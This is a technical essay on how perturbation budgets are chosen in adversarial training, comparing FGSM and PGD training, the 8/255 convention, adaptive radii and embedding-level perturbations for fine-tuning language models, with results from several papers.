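The linear theory starts from an exact formula for the worst case, which exists because a linear function has the same slope at every input. A neural network's slope varies with the input, so there is no general formula for the exact maximum loss under attack. If g is the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the input, the linear formula predicts that an ℓ∞ attack raises the loss by δ‖g‖₁, a result that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives for every ℓp norm. This prediction is accurate only if g stays nearly constant across all allowed shifts.

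Training therefore relies on a search in small steps, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) trains small classifiers on Fashion-MNIST with a typical version, which starts at a random point and takes 20 steps, each a quarter of the radius. The loss this search reaches is only a lower bound on the worst case, since a better search might find a more damaging shift.

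Adversarial training takes less computation with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the single-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used on MNIST. It needs two forward and two backward passes through the network per batch of images, compared with eleven of each for ten-step PGD. But a network trained with FGSM can be far less robust than one trained with PGD at the same nominal radius. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained networks with both methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, using a radius of 8/255 of the pixel range. The FGSM-trained network classified about 70% of test images correctly under an FGSM attack, but only 0.01% under ten-step PGD. The PGD-trained network classified 51% correctly under the same PGD attack.

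The FGSM-trained network had learned to resist shifts of particular sizes. In a separate test, it correctly classified 38% of images under an FGSM attack of size 3/255 and 91% under one of size 5/255. A true worst-case attack can't become weaker as its radius grows, because the larger set of shifts contains the smaller one.

The zero threshold is also a problem, because its derivation relies on a convex objective and a neural network's objective isn't convex. The slopes at one point describe the objective only near that point, and they can be uninformative. For example, if every weight in a network with hidden layers is zero, changing the weights of any one layer doesn't affect the output, so the slopes are zero at every radius, including δ = 0.

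### Why 8/255?

The best-known fixed radius for colour images is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 in 2017. Wang and Liu still use it in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), and Teymourian and colleagues use it on five of their six datasets. Keeping the same value lets researchers compare their results with older ones.

Teymourian and colleagues also say that people should not notice the change to an image and that the change should not alter the correct label. For these reasons, they lower the radius to 3/255 for the sixth dataset, which consists of grayscale images of kidney cells.

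Both reasons give only an upper limit on the radius. If people can't see a change of 8/255, they can't see one of 5/255 either. The limit also leaves a lot of room for judgement. Durgule's classifiers use radii of 0.1 and 0.2 (about 26/255 and 51/255) on 28 × 28 grayscale images, the same size as the kidney cell images. These radii are 9 to 17 times the radius for the cells. The difference may be reasonable, since the outline of a shirt stays visible under changes that would hide the texture of a cell, but neither paper measures this.

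The distance between classes would give a computable upper limit on the radius. If two images with different labels are less than 2δ apart in the attack norm, perturbations of size at most δ can turn both into the same image, so no classifier can label both correctly under attack. Half the smallest distance between differently labelled training images is therefore the largest radius at which perfect accuracy on attacked training images is possible. One mislabelled near-duplicate could make this limit tiny, so a low percentile of the distances would be more useful than the minimum.

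In practice, budgets don't seem to follow these distances closely. Teymourian and colleagues use 8/255 for both CIFAR-10 and PathMNIST, a collection of colorectal tissue images, although they say that classes are closer together in PathMNIST and support this with sample images.

### What a larger budget costs

Teymourian and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 at four budgets. One of their training methods was N-FGSM, which adds random noise to each image before taking a single FGSM step. The table shows N-FGSM's accuracy in per cent. The first two columns of results come from this experiment, and the last is an estimate explained below.

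| Budget | Clean accuracy, trained at this budget | Attacked accuracy, trained at this budget | Attacked accuracy, trained at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.4 | 66.4 | about 65 |
| 8/255 | 79.1 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| 12/255 | 69.4 | 37.5 | about 32 |
| 16/255 | 61.2 | 29.2 | about 18 |

The paper doesn't state the size of the attack in this experiment, but it almost certainly equalled the training budget. In the main comparison on the same type of network, where the attack has size 8/255, no method exceeds 51%, so a score of 66.4% is plausible only for a weaker attack. Each row therefore has a stronger attack than the one above, and the fall from 66.4% to 29.2% doesn't mean that larger budgets made the network less robust.

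A fairer comparison keeps the attack fixed and varies the training budget. The paper separately reports how the N-FGSM network trained at the standard budget performs against attacks of 3, 5, 9, 13 and 17 out of 255, and the last column interpolates between those results. (At 8/255 the interpolation gives 48.6%, which is very close to the reported 48.7%.)

If the expected attack has size 4/255, training at that radius is better than training at 8/255, with accuracy about one percentage point higher under attack and eight points higher on clean images. Against an attack of 16/255, training at 16/255 gains about 12 points under attack but loses 18 on clean images, so the better choice depends on how often attacks occur. As in the linear trade-off, protecting against stronger attacks lowers clean accuracy.

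A large radius can also make the search algorithm fail. MultiGrad, another single-step method in the same experiment, had 36.7% accuracy under attack at a radius of 12/255 and 0% at 16/255. So the largest usable radius depends on the training algorithm as well as the data.

Training perturbations can exceed the stated radius. N-FGSM shifts each pixel by random noise of up to twice the radius, then adds a step equal to the radius, and doesn't clip the result. A pixel can therefore move by up to three times the stated radius, and about half of the pixels move by more than the radius. When Teymourian and colleagues halved the step but left the stated radius at 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 79.1% to 86.6%, nearly the clean accuracy of training at 4/255, and attacked accuracy fell from 48.7% to 39.8%. The attacks used for training in two papers may therefore differ considerably in strength even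 when the reported radius is the same.

### Budgets that adapt to examples or to the model

A single radius may be too large for an image near the boundary between two classes and too small for one far from it. Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training gives each example its own radius. An attack searches for the smallest shift that changes the predicted class, and training then uses a shift of about that size. For example, an image that changes class at 2/255 gets a radius of about 2/255. The radii can grow as training moves the boundary away from the examples, but the analyst still has to choose a maximum.

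Wang and Liu describe MMA as using smaller perturbations for hard examples, and their experiments give some support for this approach. They measured how much an attack changed a network's raw class scores on CIFAR-10. In an ordinarily trained network, the scores changed more on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed, but after adversarial training they changed less. Wang and Liu conclude that the network has already learned the hard examples too thoroughly, and that making its scores on them even more stable would not help much. Part of the pattern could have a simpler cause, since an image close to the boundary needs only a small change in scores to cross it. Wang and Liu's remedy changes the training objective and keeps the radius at 8/255.

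Other methods start with a small or zero radius and increase it during training. This can make early training easier, but the analyst has to choose the final radius in some other way.

SORA, a method proposed by Teymourian and colleagues, adapts the step size instead. This makes a given radius work better but doesn't help to choose it. SORA treats the loss along the attack direction as a quadratic curve and estimates where the curve peaks. If the slope falls by 10% over one step, for example, the peak should be about ten such steps from the start. The method caps this estimate at twice the radius and draws the step for each pixel at random between zero and the capped value. On CIFAR-10 the estimate reached the cap in nearly every batch, so the fixed radius still determined the size of the attack. On PathMNIST the step kept changing, and removing the adjustment cut accuracy under attack from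 46% to 17%.

### Budgets for text

Words can't be changed by small amounts, so researchers who train language models adversarially usually perturb the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the model. People can't see these numbers as they see pixel brightness, so the radius can't be based on how large a change a person would notice.

Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, use embedding perturbations to fine-tune language models on small datasets. They keep most of the model fixed and train only a small number of weights. After three epochs of ordinary training, they repeat these steps for each batch:

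1. Compute the embeddings and the clean loss.
2. Shift every coordinate of the embeddings by ε in the direction that should raise the loss.
3. Compute the perturbed loss. If it is below the clean loss, divide ε by ten and try again, up to a set number of times.
4. Update the trainable weights to reduce the perturbed loss.

Step 3 is needed because the gradient only predicts the effect of small shifts. On a quadratic curve that rises, peaks and falls again, the loss returns to its clean value at twice the distance to the peak. The tenfold cuts therefore bring an excessive ε down to between 0.2 and 2 times that distance to the peak. But a radius far too small also passes the test, since a tiny step uphill still raises the loss. The rule can correct a radius too large for the attack to work, but it can't find the radius that gives the best model.

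Cohen and colleagues chose the radius by grid search. They trained on 1,000 customer questions from Banking77, a dataset with 77 categories of banking request, and compared the accuracy each radius produced. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 66.4%.

| ℓ∞ budget ε | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.4 |
| 0.001 | 63.0 |
| 0.0001 | 72.9 |
| 0.00001 | 67.4 |

The useful range of ε is narrow. One step up the grid from the best value gives a worse result than no adversarial training, and one step down loses most of the gain. Cohen and colleagues chose 0.0001, and its score on the grid, 72.9%, is also the method's result in their main comparison. They seem to have chosen ε using the same scores they report, which would exaggerate the gain of 6.4 points. With a tenth of the training data, the gains on three other datasets were smaller, between 0.5 and 2.5 points. The paper lists the sensitivity of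 ε across datasets as a limitation and suggests tuning it automatically.

They also measured how real text noise moves embeddings, by comparing clean sentences with versions that had deleted, swapped or misspelled words. The shifts were small, roughly symmetric around zero and spread over many coordinates, which they took as a reason to use the ℓ∞ norm. They chose ε from the accuracy grid, although they could have set it to a high percentile of these shifts.

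Some typing errors move the embeddings farther than any reasonable radius. Deleting a letter from "card", for example, splits one familiar unit of text into two rare ones. On a word-relation task with deleted letters, ordinary fine-tuning scored 60.7%, and adversarial training within an embedding radius scored only 60.8%. A variant that also trains on the most damaging single-letter edit scored 65.1%. For such noise, the analyst has to choose a list of edits instead of a radius.

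The scale of the values being perturbed also matters. When Cohen and colleagues perturbed a deeper layer instead of the embeddings, accuracy fell from 58% to between 6% and 7%. If they used the same ε throughout, it may have been too large for the deeper layers.

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) ties the radius to the data. Its classifier receives two blocks of numerical features for each text, and each block gets a radius equal to 25% of its mean absolute feature value. If that mean is 0.4, for example, the radius is 0.1. The radii are calculated once from all 24,665 training examples and then stay fixed. As with standardising the inputs of a linear model, the radius's size relative to the features doesn't depend on their units. But the 25% is still a choice, and the radius doesn't shrink as data accumulate.

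### Can simulated noise set the radius?

The method most similar to the linear rule chooses a weight penalty. Van Cutsem, Sardy and Ma (2024), in *Validation-Free Sparse Learning*, extend the quantile universal threshold from lasso to neural networks. They penalise the first-layer weights, the only ones applied directly to the inputs. If all of these weights are zero, the network predicts the same constant for every input, which is correct when the outcomes are pure noise.

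van Cutsem and colleagues adapt the linear theory to neural networks with two changes. First, they scale each row of the later layers' weights to length one and require an activation function with a bounded slope. Otherwise, tiny first-layer weights could keep the penalty low while later layers scaled the result back up. Second, they require the constant fit to be only a local minimum, whereas the linear theory requires it to be the best solution overall. They can then choose the penalty λ by simulating pure noise, without cross-validation.

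A network with one hidden unit shows the connection with lasso. Suppose its output weight is 1, its activation has a slope of at most 1, and the loss is half the sum of squared errors. When the first-layer weights are zero, a small change to one of them reduces the loss at a rate of at most ‖Xᵀ(y − ȳ)‖∞. The constant fit is therefore a local minimum if λ, the slope of the penalty at zero, exceeds this value. Lasso with an intercept sets all its coefficients to zero above the same threshold.

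This threshold depends only on the penalty's slope at zero, so the penalty can flatten out for larger weights. Van Cutsem and colleagues use λ|θ| / (1 + |θ|^0.9) for each weight θ. The penalty on a weight of 10 is then about 1.1λ, compared with 10λ in lasso, so the weights on inputs that matter shrink less. The penalty from a perturbation radius can't flatten out this way, because in a linear model the damage from an attack grows in proportion to the coefficients.

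#### A local threshold for the radius

The same idea gives a local zero threshold for adversarial training, although this is a derivation, not a published method. ReLU activations pass positive values unchanged and replace negative values with zero. If a ReLU network's first-layer weights are small enough and its hidden units have nonzero biases, no unit switches on or off near the data, so the network is exactly linear there. As long as some hidden unit can affect the output, the constant fit is a local minimum of the squared-error objective exactly when δ is at or above the zero threshold for linear regression with an intercept. Simulating noise for the network would therefore return the linear default radius.

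That radius would probably not stop a network from fitting noise. Training starts from random weights that aren't close to zero, so it may never come near the constant fit. A flexible enough network can also fit completely random labels at any radius below half the smallest distance between training inputs, by predicting each input's assigned label throughout its neighbourhood. Overlap between neighbourhoods prevents this, as it does for the kernel methods that train on input shifts, and that overlap depends on the spacing of the inputs, not on their correlation with noise.

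CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 3,072 values per image. For a two-class problem of that size with equal classes, the linear rule with shuffled labels would give a radius of about 1.2/255 if the values were uncorrelated and had a standard deviation of a quarter of the pixel range. Correlation between neighbouring pixels would lower this. The usual radius of 8/255 is therefore more than six times what would be needed to suppress chance correlations in a linear model.

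#### Noise in the inputs

Measured sensor noise could also be used to set the radius, though none of the methods above uses it. One could photograph the same scene repeatedly, record how much each pixel varies, and take a high percentile of that variation. This would give a threat radius for that camera, because it estimates errors in the inputs rather than noise in the outcomes. The radius would be cautious, since random noise does far less damage than an attack of the same size.
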